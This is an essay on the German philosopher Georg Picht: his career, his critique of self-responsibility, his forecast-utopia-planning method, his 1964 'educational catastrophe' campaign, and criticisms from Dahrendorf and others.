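# Georg Picht's ethics of responsibility for the scientific-technical age

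## Who Georg Picht was and the debate he entered

Georg Picht (1913–1982) was a German philosopher, classicist and educator. From 1958 until his death he headed the Forschungsstätte der Evangelischen Studiengemeinschaft (FEST), a Protestant research institute in Heidelberg where theologians, scientists and lawyers worked on interdisciplinary problems. In the late 1960s he argued that humanity had entered a scientific-technical age, his name for a civilisation whose survival depends on science and the technology built from it. Picht concluded that because people in such a civilisation can wreck their own future, they are responsible for it and therefore have to forecast, imagine and plan.

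Most West Germans knew Georg Picht for his work outside philosophy, above all his 1964 warning of an educational catastrophe. In *Georg Picht*, an English selection of his writings, Rudolph and Johannes Picht (2022) recall that the wider public noticed only in 1971 that it had been listening to a philosopher. That year, a German weekly ran his portrait in a series that also covered Karl Popper, Ernst Bloch and Max Horkheimer.

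### The classicist and the school

Picht came from a family of scholars and churchmen. The historian Silvio Reichelt, in *Dem Gemeinwesen ‚Bundesrepublik‘ eine intellektuell begründete Richtung geben*, lists Ernst Curtius, the excavator of Olympia, and the Romance scholar Ernst Robert Curtius among Picht's relatives. Picht studied classics first. Martin Heidegger was his teacher, and Plato and Kant were his main guides in philosophy. He opposed the Nazis and kept out of public life under them. Poor health exempted him from military service, and he taught at the University of Freiburg from 1942 to 1945.

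The Freiburg faculty encouraged Picht to stay, but in 1946 he took over the Birklehof, a boarding school in the Black Forest, and ran it for about ten years. He had already worked there from 1940 to 1942, according to IxTheo's library catalogue entry *Picht, Georg 1913-1982*. He later wrote that he had wanted a way of life that would force him to test words and thoughts daily against the running of a community.

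The school led him into politics. In 1953 he became the youngest of the twenty members of the German Committee for Education, an independent advisory body, and he served for ten years. At first he defended the classical grammar school as the only proper preparation for the academic professions. Reichelt gives a circle of reform-minded industrialists much of the credit for changing Picht's mind, because through them he learned directly what a technical economy demanded of schools.

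In his classical scholarship, Picht rejected one version of planning on philosophical grounds, though he later became an advocate of planning. In a 1960 essay on Parmenides, the early Greek thinker for whom true being never changes, he argued that the Greeks experienced truth as something eternally present, and that modern science inherited this as "timeless" truth. He wrote that the last consequence of this inheritance was "total planning", an attempt to make history itself obey logic, and he wanted philosophy to find a way out of it. Seven years later he published a book with *Planung* ("planning") in its title.

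### Weizsäcker and the bomb

Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a physicist who also became a philosopher, was a distant relative and childhood friend of Picht's. In 1938 he told Picht that a nuclear bomb might be possible, which made Picht one of the first outsiders to know. Picht did not share Heidegger's view that science "does not think". As Rudolph and Picht reconstruct it, Georg Picht concluded from Weizsäcker's news that philosophers had to determine the area within which natural science is true and ask what makes human responsibility in history possible at all. He also thought that scholarly essays for experts could not accomplish the second task, and that the philosopher had to move from insight to political action.

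Weizsäcker worked on the German nuclear programme from 1939 to 1942, but in April 1957 he led the Göttingen Declaration, in which eighteen nuclear scientists opposed nuclear weapons for the new West German army. He sat on FEST's scientific board for many years. When he received the Peace Prize of the German Book Trade in 1963, Picht gave the speech in his honour and said that present-day politicians could no longer manage without "scientifically trained reason". Weizsäcker later directed a Max Planck Institute in Starnberg for research on the conditions of life in the scientific-technical world, a subject close to Picht's own.

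### What FEST was for

The institute was formed in early 1957, when a circle of about a hundred scholars attached to the Protestant academies, the church's conference centres, merged with a foundation set up by six regional churches. The research centre moved to Heidelberg in April 1958. Its sponsors included the West German regional churches and the national Protestant church (EKD). The historian Claudia Lepp (in *Ein protestantischer Think Tank in den langen sechziger Jahren der Bundesrepublik*) counts three researchers at the start and fifteen in 1975. In the 1960s, commissions of fifteen to twenty outside scholars from different fields did most of the work.

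The immediate reason for a church institute to take up nuclear weapons was a dispute within the church. West Germany was rearming, the church had agreed to supply chaplains to the army, and Protestants were close to splitting over nuclear weapons. In 1957 Hermann Kunst, who was both military bishop and the church's representative to the government in Bonn, asked for a scientific commission to calm the dispute. Its members were physicists, theologians, historians, lawyers and officers, and included Weizsäcker and Picht. In 1959 they published the Heidelberg Theses, whose core, the "complementarity thesis", set conditions under which Christians with opposed views on nuclear arms could remain in one church. The wording was open to several readings, which Lepp thinks allowed the theses to serve for years as a minimal consensus. Picht held that soldiers in the nuclear age exist to prevent war,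 and that they protect their country only as long as they do not have to fight.

Picht also had a more ambitious reason. He wrote in 1963 that, in a world given over to science, the church could legitimately found an institute to look for an Archimedean point from which to question science as a whole. He similarly argued that the churches were the proper sponsors of peace research because they could shield it from political special interests. The record only partly supports this claim. Kunst, who as a military bishop was not a disinterested party, suggested and at first paid for the peace commission that FEST set up in 1967. But when Defence Minister Franz Josef Strauß withheld support from an earlier FEST study of the army, Picht criticised him in print. The 1967 commission had about eighty collaborators and studied peace as a "condition of life" in the scientific-technical age. Its members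 published eight volumes between autumn 1969 and May 1972.

The debate came to technology through physics. From 1949 Günter Howe, a mathematician who later joined FEST, organised yearly talks in Göttingen between physicists and theologians, though the participants, especially the theologians, showed little interest in going beyond their own subjects. In 1961 a younger group formed around the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe and the physicist Wolf Häfele, chief designer of the German fast-breeder reactor project, and discussed the ethics of civilian nuclear power. This alliance ended in a dispute over energy policy. After protests against a planned reactor at Wyhl, the regional church of Baden asked FEST for advice, and Häfele dismissed the resulting 1977 report as one-sided and in large part unscientific.

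Picht had his best chance to turn ideas into institutions in the field of the environment. At the end of 1970 the Interior Ministry put him in charge of a group of professors who were to design a system of scientific advice on environmental policy. Their sixty-page report of July 1971 contained a proposal for three bodies:

- an independent institute to study how social and natural processes interact;
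- a scientific council to prepare alternatives for political decision;
- a government office, with all the responsible ministries represented, to turn those alternatives into bills.

A FEST colleague, Constanze Eisenbart, reported that the minister had adopted most of this. Lepp agrees with later research that found only rudiments of it in the government's programme. The expert council that followed remained dependent on the government, and the Federal Environment Agency, founded in 1974, had no power to give orders or enforce controls. Picht called the agency a "perverted ARGUS", after the hundred-eyed giant of Greek myth.

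### The Tübingen Memorandum and its authors' critics

In 1961 Picht and seven other prominent Protestants wrote the Tübingen Memorandum, a short paper on the state of West German politics. Howe, Weizsäcker and the jurist Ludwig Raiser also came from FEST. The other four were the physicist Werner Heisenberg, the education lawyer Hellmut Becker, the broadcasting director Klaus von Bismarck and the church leader Joachim Beckmann. The Tübingen Memorandum accused all the parties of hiding realities from voters and putting off urgent decisions, with examples from foreign policy, armaments, civil defence, social policy and schools. Picht wrote the part on education. The memorandum used no theological arguments. Its preamble complained of illusions and a lack of planning and foresight, which is close to the theme of Picht's later books.

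They had meant the text for private talks with Protestant members of parliament, but after someone leaked parts of it, they published the whole. The public argument was then almost entirely about their criticism of the official aim of restoring Germany within its 1937 borders, an aim that meant rejecting the Oder-Neisse line as the frontier with Poland. Reichelt doubts that the Protestant church would have issued its own conciliatory paper on the eastern question as early as 1965 without this precedent. That paper helped to make Willy Brandt's policy towards Eastern Europe acceptable after 1969.

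Contemporaries unkindly called the group the "Protestant mafia", but its members did have influence that came from family, friendship and committee seats rather than from voters. In 1964 Picht gathered an informal brains trust for Fritz Erler, who led the Social Democrats (SPD) in parliament. Erler liked the discussions but disliked Picht's disdain for party politics, and insisted that experts advise while government and parliament decide. Rudolf Augstein, the publisher of *Der Spiegel*, made the same objection in 1969 and nicknamed Picht a "professional Cassandra". A year later the journalist Claus Grossner asked in *Die Zeit* to whom these scientifically trained elites were accountable. The question was awkward for Picht, who had made responsibility his subject, and Erler's division of labour between experts and politicians answers it better than anything in the group's own practice.

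### How planning became respectable

Planning had a bad reputation in the early Federal Republic. The historian Elke Seefried (2017, in *Zukünfte. Eine kurze Geschichte der Zukunftsforschung seit 1945*) traces this to the planned economy of communist East Germany, from which West Germans were determined to distance themselves. The large state research projects of the Nazi years also left researchers with no planning tradition they could decently continue.

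In the 1960s, government planning gained support. The economic boom seemed to give governments room to look ahead, American think tanks impressed German visitors, and people hoped computers would make decisions rational. A new school of politicians wanted to use Keynesian methods to steer the business cycle and similar methods in other fields. The SPD was particularly interested in planning, and in autumn 1963 it had already adopted Picht's proposal for an education-planning department in the federal science ministry. By the end of the decade, the Chancellery had its own planning department, which commissioned studies from outside researchers.

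Some of those researchers belonged to a new field, futures research (*Zukunftsforschung*), whose members tried to study and shape possible futures by scientific means. In *Zukünfte*, Seefried (2015) defines the field loosely because its members were scientists who also saw themselves as designers of the future. Many of the methods came from the RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank that the US Air Force had founded. Its staff built computer simulations and invented the Delphi survey, in which experts estimate when certain developments will occur and how probable they are, see the group's results, give reasons where they dissent, and estimate again. The experts in RAND's 1964 study expected central "information banks" by 1980, a reasonable guess, and people on Mars by 2000.

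West German enthusiasts went beyond forecasting. In 1968 the founders of a Berlin centre for futures research declared that there were many possible futures and that people could shape them by intervening. In the 1950s, researchers had used the plural "futures" as a cautious way to admit that nobody could know for certain what was coming. By the late 1960s, many in the field took it to mean that people could choose among them. The Berlin centre offered to model almost any area of policy but had little success at first because its staff overestimated how far society behaves like a system.

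Seefried distinguishes three schools:

| School | Representatives | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | Bertrand de Jouvenel, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker | To reflect philosophically on which futures are possible and desirable |
| Empirical-positivist | Herman Kahn, Karl Steinbuch | To produce correct predictions from models, trends and expert surveys |
| Critical-emancipatory | Robert Jungk, Ossip Flechtheim | To question existing power and let citizens design futures from below |

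In the 2015 book she calls the first school "normative-ontological". Its two representatives wanted to restore order to a world that technical change had disrupted, and they regarded thinking about the future as partly an art that some people have a gift for. Picht fits best beside his friend. His background in philosophy and Protestantism and his work through select commissions set him apart from both Jungk and the engineers.

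Picht raised ecological concerns before most futures researchers did. In radio lectures that Lepp dates to the summer of 1968, he discussed overpopulation, world food supply and ecology, while most of his colleagues were still confident about technology. Seefried (2023), in *Geschichte der Zukunft*, places the ecological turn of futures research in 1970–71, shortly before *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study in which a computer model showed growth ending in collapse.

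### A guide to the texts

Picht wrote essays, lectures and reports more readily than long treatises. The works that matter most for his ethics of responsibility are these:

- **1967:** "Der Begriff der Verantwortung" ("The Concept of Responsibility"), first printed in a volume in honour of Bishop Kunst.
- **1967:** *Prognose, Utopie, Planung* ("Forecast, Utopia, Planning"), his main statement on method.
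- **1969:** *Mut zur Utopie* ("Courage for Utopia"), the radio lectures in book form. Picht (1969), in *Mut zur Utopie*, fitted twelve of them into 154 pages on what the subtitle calls the great tasks of the future.
- **1969:** *Wahrheit, Vernunft, Verantwortung* ("Truth, Reason, Responsibility"), philosophical studies. Picht reprinted the responsibility essay here, along with the one on Parmenides.
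- **1980–81:** *Hier und Jetzt* ("Here and Now"), two volumes of collected essays with the subtitle "Philosophising after Auschwitz and Hiroshima".
- **1992:** *Zukunft und Utopie* ("Future and Utopia"), posthumous. Picht's *Zukunft und Utopie* (1992) is the eighth volume of the study edition that Eisenbart began with Picht's *Vorlesungen und Schriften* (1985).

Little of this work is available in English. Springer advertised Rudolph and Picht's *Georg Picht* (2023) as the first presentation of his key texts in English. Its fifteen chapters include the Parmenides essay, studies of Kant and human rights, "The Philosophical Concept of Ethics" (1978) and a late piece on evil, but neither the responsibility essay nor any of the planning texts. The editors say that *Mut zur Utopie* appeared in several languages but don't name them. The German originals remain the best source for his argument about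 forecasting, utopia and planning.

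## What Picht meant by responsibility

Picht's books on planning depend on the concept of responsibility he worked out in "Der Begriff der Verantwortung", a short essay reprinted in *Wahrheit, Vernunft, Verantwortung* (1969) and translated into English in the journal *Religion* as *The concept of responsibility* (1998). The essay is a sketch that Picht added to in later writings. Nishimura (西村, 1986) brought these writings together in *G・ピヒトの責任論* ("G. Picht's Theory of Responsibility") and found that Picht's main target was self-responsibility, the idea that a free person answers for himself and only to himself.

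### From the court to the Last Judgement

*Verantwortung* began as a legal term, following the Latin *respondere*, to answer before a court, either as the accused or as an advocate for somebody else. Klawitter's *Traktat zum Topos Verantwortung* ("Treatise on the Topic of Responsibility") dates the first German uses to the second half of the fifteenth century. *Ethics of responsibility in a theological perspective*, by the theologian Wolfgang Huber (2020), puts them about a hundred years later.

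Because German adopted the word so late, Picht suspected a link with the inquisitorial trial, in which the judge investigates the case himself and questions the accused. The dates fit, since this procedure was spreading in the German lands at about that time. The link remains a conjecture, but his argument doesn't depend on it. The example of the advocate is more useful to his argument, because an advocate answers for another person's affairs and not for his own acts.

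The word then moved into Christian ethics. Paul had written to the Corinthians that everyone must appear before the judgement seat of Christ and receive what their deeds deserve. Unlike a court, which tries a single charge, Christ judges a person's whole life, including their thoughts. Each believer therefore had to spend a lifetime preparing an answer alone. This required believers to know the state of their own souls, and the Latin word for that knowledge, *conscientia*, meant both conscience and self-consciousness. The idea of the self-responsible individual, which Picht criticises, owes much to this tradition.

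Huber adds that the worldly and the heavenly judge both look mainly at what people have already done, and that a long time passed before anyone used "responsibility" for a worthwhile task still ahead. Picht wanted to use the word mainly for such tasks.

### Entrusted people come before one's own acts

Picht finds two relations in every responsibility. A person is responsible *for* something that needs his care, and *before* an authority that entrusted it to him and can ask how he looked after it. A headmaster, as Picht had been, is responsible for the pupils and before the parents who sent them. Huber describes much the same structure, with a person, a matter and a judge, so this part of Picht's account is not unusual.

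Picht's own claim is that the "for" relation covers the entrusted persons and things first, and the bearer's acts and decisions second. Most people would say instead that they are responsible for what they have done. The headmaster has to care about his own decisions because they affect the pupils. He had charge of the pupils before he decided anything, so he is responsible for whatever happens to them, whether or not he did it.

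Imputation starts from the act. Kant, whom Klawitter quotes at length on this, defined imputation as the judgement that someone is the free author of an action that falls under a law, so it requires both a free act and a law. In his lectures on ethics, he gave the example of a drunk man. We can ascribe the man's actions to him, but we can't impute them, because he did not act freely. We can, however, impute his drunkenness.

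Picht thinks that this leaves out a great deal of what people ordinarily call responsibility, and Nishimura collects three kinds of case from his writings:

- **Omissions.** We mostly call people to account for something they failed to do. In an example of Nishimura's, a tenant forgets to lock the front gate and a burglar robs another flat. The open gate did not cause the burglary, and it could just as well have let a neighbour's relative wait indoors. The tenant is responsible all the same.
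- **The past.** People may have to answer for events that happened before their time.
- **Ignorance.** People may have to answer for a wrong that they did not recognise as one when they did it.

Of these cases, omissions support Picht's view most strongly. Lawyers impute omissions, but normally to someone who already had a duty to act, such as a lifeguard, and this earlier duty is what Picht means by entrustment. Responsibility for the past is harder to defend. A German born after 1945 could not have prevented the crimes of the Nazi state, and it would be strange to call him guilty of them, but he may still owe something to the survivors. Picht's claim is plausible if responsibility means this kind of obligation rather than blame.

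Picht also limits responsibility to what people could influence, since otherwise everyone would be responsible for everything. He calls a process an event (*Geschehnis*) if people could affect it, even when it runs by natural laws and nobody has yet interfered. Responsibility therefore grows with technology, because every new power to intervene turns more natural processes into events.

This rests on the view of time that Picht had set against the Greek idea of eternal truth. He argues that in history the past is fixed and leaves room for several futures, but not for every future. People can refuse to see their lives this way and let natural and social processes run on as if these had nothing to do with them. Picht therefore calls history "a possibility in nature", which people may realise or neglect. For him, being responsible *for* something means, in its deepest sense, making history happen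 at all. Nishimura traces the duties to preserve humanity and to protect nature back to this responsibility.

### A famine that is nobody's job

Suppose harvests fail on two continents and the world has enough grain, but in the wrong places. Picht discussed the world's food supply in his radio lectures, but this example is invented. Someone who thinks in terms of imputation will look for a free act that broke a law, and will find nobody to hold responsible. A minister kept the national reserve at home, as the law required. Traders sold to the highest bidder under valid contracts, and farmers grew cattle feed because it paid better. Each of them acted lawfully, and none of them caused the famine. International agencies can collect figures and ship aid, but they can't order a government to open its stores.

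On Picht's account, the search for who is responsible for a famine starts with the hungry. People do not control the rain, but they control storage, transport, prices and plant breeding, so the famine is an event for which human beings are responsible. The important omission is that nobody set up an authority able to move the grain. Responsibility for that omission falls on everyone who could have helped to set one up, above all the governments with surpluses. Their responsibility begins with creating this authority, and they meet it through forecasting and planning.

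In Nishimura's reconstruction, Picht says that the people and things in someone's care come before that person's acts, and that responsibility, unlike an office's area of competence, has no limit that anyone could fix in principle. Nishimura adds that existing institutions are not the only source of an entrusted task. Together these points imply that a responsibility can exist before any competent body does.

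These claims do not imply that a task determines who must take it on, and Nishimura attributes no such principle to Picht. One can work out from the famine what a competent body would need, such as reserves, ships and some power over exports. But the famine does not settle whether the grain-exporting countries or the United Nations should provide these, which depends on power, money and consent.

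When no existing person or institution can do what is needed, individuals still have a duty to help form a group that can. A critic will object that nobody can have a duty to do what nobody can do, so if no person or institution can end the famine, the hungry suffer a misfortune and no one has failed them. The best reply is to look at smaller cases. Suppose five strangers on a beach see a drowning swimmer whom they could reach only by forming a chain. None of them can save the swimmer alone, and there is no rescue team. If they just stand there, we still blame them, because each could have called the others together.

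This answers the charge that such a duty is empty, but it works best in cases like the one on the beach, where everyone can see the first step and expect the others to join in. With billions of people and a danger decades away, neither condition holds reliably, and Picht's concept contains no rule for dividing up the work. Nishimura admits that the concept settles neither who is responsible for what nor where shared responsibility ends. He argues that a concept can only fix the attitude with which people approach such questions, and that answering them will always be risky. That defence is reasonable for a philosopher of ethics but less satisfactory for Picht, who wanted governments to act on his ideas.

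Volunteers also take up tasks that nobody has been assigned. Picht's circle took on national questions that voters had not asked it to settle. According to Nishimura, Picht knew that people can serve a task they think is good and later find out it was bad, and he had no test that would tell them in advance. If so, volunteers need somebody to check them, and it matters greatly whom they answer to.

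### The judge who owes nature no answer

In a 1978 essay on justification and justice, which he reprinted in *Hier und Jetzt*, Picht described how knowledge and responsibility became separate, a history that Klawitter retraces. The Greeks used the phrase *logon didonai*, "to give an account", for both a defence in court and a philosophical argument. In Plato's *Laches*, Nicias says that anyone who talks with Socrates ends up having to explain how he lives now and how he has lived before. The same test applied to the speaker's life and his claim to knowledge. Picht concludes that the Greeks did not separate freedom, where responsibility belongs, from truth, where knowledge belongs.

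From the late Middle Ages, philosophers called a statement of something known to be true a *iudicium*, a judgement, which made the knower a kind of judge. In Descartes's account, perception and understanding present the matter, and the will judges it by affirming or denying it. Kant applied the comparison to natural science, writing that reason should approach nature like an appointed judge who compels the witnesses to answer his questions. This judge somewhat resembles the inquisitorial judge in the history of the word "responsibility".

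Kant compares reason studying nature to a judge questioning a witness. The judge answers to the legislator, not to the witness, and in Kant's philosophy reason is also the legislator. Scientists who work on this model ask which laws nature follows, not what natural things are in their own right. They have to justify their methods and results, but the procedure doesn't require them to justify what their knowledge does to the world.

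Picht finds the same circle in Kant's ethics. The categorical imperative requires people to act only on principles that they could will as a universal law. Picht grants that this lifts a person out of private interest, but he reads it as the demand of a free will whose whole purpose is to make itself possible. The will is therefore responsible for itself and before itself. He adds that this unity of the will with itself might be an illusion that reason produces and cannot see through, and that a theory of self-responsibility offers no way to detect the error.

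The discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 shows what worried Picht. The chemists and physicists involved had investigated a scientific question and answered it correctly. By the standards of their science they had nothing else to account for, yet within months people were thinking about bombs. One cannot blame the discovery for Hiroshima, since thousands of separate acts lie between them.

This reading of Kant is too severe. Kant uses the judge as an image for how experiments work, and he never exempted scientists from the moral law. Klawitter objects that Kant's command to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means already contains a responsibility for humanity's existence. Huber goes further in defending autonomy, arguing that only someone who can weigh reasons and decide for himself can be responsible, so responsibility follows from taking freedom seriously rather than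 competing with it.

Picht can concede both points and still defend a narrower claim. The rules of good research do not cover consequences, and Kant's moral law applies to them mainly through the free acts of particular people. Neither covers a danger that results from many correct experiments and lawful decisions combined. Kant also recognizes no duty owed to nature itself. These gaps are enough to justify looking for a wider concept of responsibility, but they do not show that modern philosophy caused irresponsible science.

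### Before whom, without God?

It is hard to say before whom people are responsible for humanity's future. No court has jurisdiction over it, and parliaments answer to living voters. Future people cannot question anyone now, and they will never exist if the present generation fails badly enough. Humanity could answer to itself, but that would be the self-responsibility that Picht rejects. Picht, as a Christian, could say that people answer before God. His concept of responsibility came from the belief in a last judgement, and Klawitter suggests that this origin may limit how far philosophy alone can explain the concept.

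Nishimura finds a philosophical answer in the essays of *Hier und Jetzt*. Picht writes that every other expectation about the future can prove wrong, but we are certain to die. Expecting death distances us from time, but thought cannot go beyond time to see what, if anything, lies there. Picht calls this limit the "nothing of thinking" and refuses to say whether it is something or nothing. From that distance, we see a life as a single whole and have to ask what it amounts to. This is how people come to feel that they owe an account, and it also turns their attention to whatever is in their care.

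Picht considers it an "open question" to whom people are responsible. He thinks this openness keeps them accountable. People who invent an answer, or stop asking, also cut themselves off from the people and things they are responsible for. Borrowing a term from Marx, he calls the state of mind behind invented answers false consciousness.

The argument from death is the best reply to anyone who thinks the theory fails without God, since an atheist will also die and can ask what his life amounts to. But the reply proves less than Picht needs. The thought of death may lead one person to feed the hungry and another to enjoy the years that are left. Saying that the second has repressed the question assumes what Picht set out to show. The argument also concerns one person's death, which is certain, whereas the end of humanity is only possible. The first person is obliged to act because the hungry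 are in need and he could help them. Both reasons belong to the "for" relation, so that half of Picht's theory holds up quite well without theology.

A secular reader also loses a reason for hope in the face of failure. Huber explains that in Christian teaching a person is responsible for her deeds but not identical with them, so she can fail and still hope for salvation. Picht asks people to accept responsibility without fixed limits and without a sure way to tell which task is right. Nishimura notes that they are tempted to put such tasks out of mind because there are so many and failure is so likely. Picht responds with a "genuine hope" that appears when every false hope has gone, which is easier to accept for someone who believes in grace. People without that belief need smaller shares of responsibility that they can manage, and public institutions to which they can answer for them.

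## Forecast, utopia and plan: Picht's method and the case against it

In *Prognose, Utopie, Planung* (1967), Picht proposed three steps by which an institution that accepts responsibility for the future could find out what to do. These were a scientific forecast, a scientific utopia and scientific planning, and they were meant to produce "directives for action" that a government could follow.

### What each step supplies

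Picht defines a forecast (*Prognose*) more strictly than everyday usage does. Forecasters must mark out a field, use all the available information to establish which developments will occur in it, analyse the conditions under which this holds, and calculate how probable it is. By this standard, "there will be a famine in 1985" is only a prophecy. It becomes something like a forecast when someone adds that a famine is probable if the population keeps growing at its present rate and harvests don't improve. Eberspaecher (2017), writing about futures research, thinks Picht's definition is still valid.

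Many of these conditions depend on what people do. Waterkamp (1967), in *Gesellschaftspolitische Optionen einer Zukunftsplanung*, borrowed an example from Bertrand de Jouvenel. Someone who has watched traffic and air pollution increase for years expects both to keep increasing and can do little about it. A government can make the same extrapolation and then act to change the trend. Forecasters can work out what the air will be like with and without limits on cars, but their calculations don't determine how much mobility people should give up for clean air.

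That choice requires a utopia, which for Picht is a picture of a future that deliberate action could bring about. Planners then work out how to get there from the present: who has to do what, in which order and with what money. Carrying out the plan changes the conditions behind the original forecast, so the forecasters have to start again.

People who only forecast end up adapting to whatever is most likely. A utopia without a forecast may be impossible to achieve, and without a plan it remains only an idea. Planning alone is probably the most dangerous of the three, because a competent planner can serve any goal.

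### A utopia within limits

Picht wanted an "enlightened" utopia and used forecasts to distinguish it from wishful thinking, so the distinction is only as reliable as the forecasts. For example, ending world hunger by next year is a wish, while creating a world grain reserve within twenty years might be a utopia in his sense.

Picht excludes total utopias, which prescribe how a whole society should live, through the goal he sets. Feasibility alone can't exclude them, because a determined dictatorship might achieve one. *Planung als Utopie* (Ruck, 2008), a short history of West German planning, quotes his "utopia of the preservation of reason and freedom", which was to inspire rational planning. A plan that took away people's ability to criticise and change it would destroy what it was supposed to preserve. This is consistent with Picht's earlier attack on "total planning" and his view that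 history leaves room for several futures. But the goal gives little guidance, because almost everybody favours reason and freedom and people disagree mainly about what to give up for them.

The radio lectures of *Mut zur Utopie* (1969), on the tasks posed by population, food and ecology, found many readers, and a 1970 printing brought the total to 24,000 copies. The historian Nicolai Hannig, in *Georg Picht. Strategien eines Medienintellektuellen* (2018), writes that the two books brought Picht into international debates. His central demand there was for supranational responsibility, which required states to give up some of their sovereignty so that politics could keep up with science and technology.

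The demand makes sense for tasks of this size, but there is nobody to take the third step. A plan for the world's grain needs an authority that can carry it out, and setting up that authority would also require a plan. Picht saw this difficulty and wrote that the planning people needed was itself still a utopia.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) contained the kind of conditional forecast that Picht's method starts from. In 1974 Picht sat on the panel at the annual meeting of the Club of Rome, the group for which the study was written. Seefried (2011) notes in *Towards the Limits to Growth?* that the oil price crisis of 1973 had by then seemed to confirm that affluence rested on fragile foundations. The satirical magazine *Pardon* interviewed Picht soon afterwards, under a headline that called an economic crisis "the best thing that can happen to us". Someone who expects growth to end in collapse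 may well welcome an interruption. But an interruption is not enough by Picht's own method, and people who lose their jobs in a crisis can reasonably ask what is supposed to come next.

### Picht's own doubts

Planning was fashionable when Picht wrote about it, but he did not share the enthusiasm. Waterkamp described great hopes that a new epoch of planning had begun, based on computers and cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. Picht pointed out that the technical world's greatest planning successes had come from irrational impulses, and he named war, terror and the pursuit of profit.

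The atomic bomb is an example. In wartime a government can take the goal for granted, spend almost without limit and keep its critics quiet. Nobody has these advantages when the task is to feed people in other countries. Picht concluded that the biggest problem was how to plan, not what to plan. He saw a huge gap between what planners could do and what urgently needed doing, but he still wanted them to start at once.

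Picht also wanted people to interpret his method "strictly pragmatically", because he worried that it could otherwise help particular interest groups, or scientists and technical specialists, to monopolise power. He thought planners had to consider from the beginning which social conditions would allow a plan to work, so bringing group interests together was a necessary part of planning. Ruck stresses that this went further than the view of other planners, who tolerated participation as something that slowed them down.

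The Social Democrat Klaus von Dohnanyi had made a related point in 1964, but he saw the voter as the planner's indispensable ally. The difference matters because farmers, employers and trade unions have associations that can send somebody to a meeting, while the hungry abroad and people not yet born, whom Picht's ethics puts first, have none. Picht's rule therefore protects planning from experts better than it protects the people for whom he wanted to plan.

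### The educational catastrophe of 1964

Picht's best-known attempt to plan came three years before his book on method. In February 1964 he published four articles on "the German educational catastrophe" in *Christ und Welt*, then the political weekly with the largest circulation, and the tabloid *Bild* summarised them. The articles already contain all three steps of his method, forecast, utopia and plan.

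Picht based his forecast on figures from the states' education ministers, who in 1963 had estimated for the first time what the school system would need up to 1970. Lambrecht (2007), in *Deutsch-deutsche Reformdebatten vor „Bologna“*, reports that Picht called the result a kind of declaration of bankruptcy. According to Herrlitz (2002), in *Eine neue "deutsche Bildungskatastrophe"?*, Picht calculated that every university graduate of the next ten years would have to become a teacher for the schools to have enough staff. Because other professions needed graduates too, he was certain that the country would find fewer than half of the teachers the ministers said it would need.

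He also warned that too few pupils were passing the Abitur, the university entrance examination. *Die Bildungsdiskussion*, a summary by the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), quotes his conclusion that an educational emergency meant an economic emergency, because the boom would soon end without qualified recruits.

The utopia was a school system with twice as many Abitur holders, in which pupils could move between types of school. Picht objected that the existing system sorted children too early into performance groups, and so into social positions. His plan was an "emergency programme" for the federal government and the states, which included:

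- larger central schools in the countryside, to reach talented children whom the old rural schools missed;
- classes at elementary and intermediate schools that led on to the Abitur as a normal route;
- teacher training that no longer kept elementary and grammar-school teachers apart;
- a national education council, and degree courses with a shorter vocational stage before the research stage.

At first, very little happened. When parliament debated education on 4 March 1964, no party, not even the SPD, was ready for thorough reform. But Herrlitz reports that the yearly number of Abitur holders had far more than doubled by 1975 and more than quadrupled by 1985. Their share of the population aged 18 to 20 rose from 6.1 per cent in 1960 to 27.1 per cent in 1998. Herrlitz thinks it very likely that without Picht's alarm there would have been no education council, no reform of rural schools and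 no such rapid rise.

That may credit Picht with too much. Lambrecht compares him with Johannes Hörnig, who headed the science department of East Germany's ruling party. In 1965 Hörnig also called for more graduates, shorter courses and continuous further training. Technical change evidently put the same pressure on both states. Picht's achievement was to make West Germans notice figures that their ministers had already published.

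It is hard to say whether the forecast was right. Picht assumed that the schools would stay roughly as they were, but they changed, partly because he had raised the alarm. So the fact that the catastrophe never came doesn't refute him or confirm the danger. His mistake was to claim certainty. By his own 1967 definition, he should have given conditions and a probability.

The country met his numerical target more fully than it achieved the rest of his utopia. Lambrecht finds that governments of the 1960s expanded the system but left its structure largely unchanged. Structural reform, with comprehensive schools and student grants, began under the coalition of Social Democrats and Free Democrats that took office in 1969. Herder Korrespondenz's *Zwischenbilanz zum bildungspolitischen Jahrzehnt*, an interview with the chairman of the education council's commission, describes a comprehensive reform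 that politicians could carry out only piece by piece. Herrlitz writes that the council's initiatives had failed by 1975 at the latest. He also cites the PISA tests, in which German pupils' results still depended heavily on their social background.

Picht's conduct in this campaign fits badly with his later rule about group interests. He told his editor that he repeated himself for "demagogic" reasons, because only repetition could ram slogans into the muddled heads of average readers. In 1965 he described with pleasure how an advisory board in Stuttgart was preparing to introduce his proposals throughout Baden-Württemberg. He explained that the board had to work very quietly so that political opponents could not organise.

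According to Hannig, who found these letters, the board's ideas started a broad expansion of the schools, but ministry officials soon drew up plans and laws without consulting the advisers, above all on universities. By the end of the decade Picht feared becoming a "decorative figure" and withdrew. He had relied on access to the ministry and had little influence left once officials stopped consulting him.

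### Dahrendorf's objection to certainty

The sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf sat on the same advisory board and also wanted the schools to expand, but in *Bildung ist Bürgerrecht* (1965) he found Picht's economic argument inadequate. To calculate how many graduates the economy will need, one has to know future developments, and Dahrendorf wrote that their distinguishing feature is their openness. He wanted the state to treat education as a civil right, and he accepted that some people would for a time have qualifications nobody needed.

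Dahrendorf was right that a pupil has a claim to a good education whether or not there is a shortage of engineers. His argument holds even if the forecast turns out wrong, whereas a policy based on expected demand loses its justification when demand falls. Picht had also complained about unfairly distributed chances, but he based his alarm on the shortage. In the terms of Picht's later method, Dahrendorf offered a better utopia and relied less on the forecast.

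Dahrendorf raised a more general objection in another 1965 book, on society and democracy in Germany, where he contrasted liberal "market rationality" with totalitarian "plan rationality". As Ruck summarises his argument, the planning mentality combines a belief that certainty is possible with distrust of decentralised, independent bodies. It leads to a bureaucratic "circle of plans" and is incompatible with a free constitution.

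Suppose a ministry plans the country's housing and gets it wrong. It would normally discover the mistake because some towns and builders had done something different and got better results. If the plan has made them all conform, the ministry has nothing to compare it with and can only respond with another plan.

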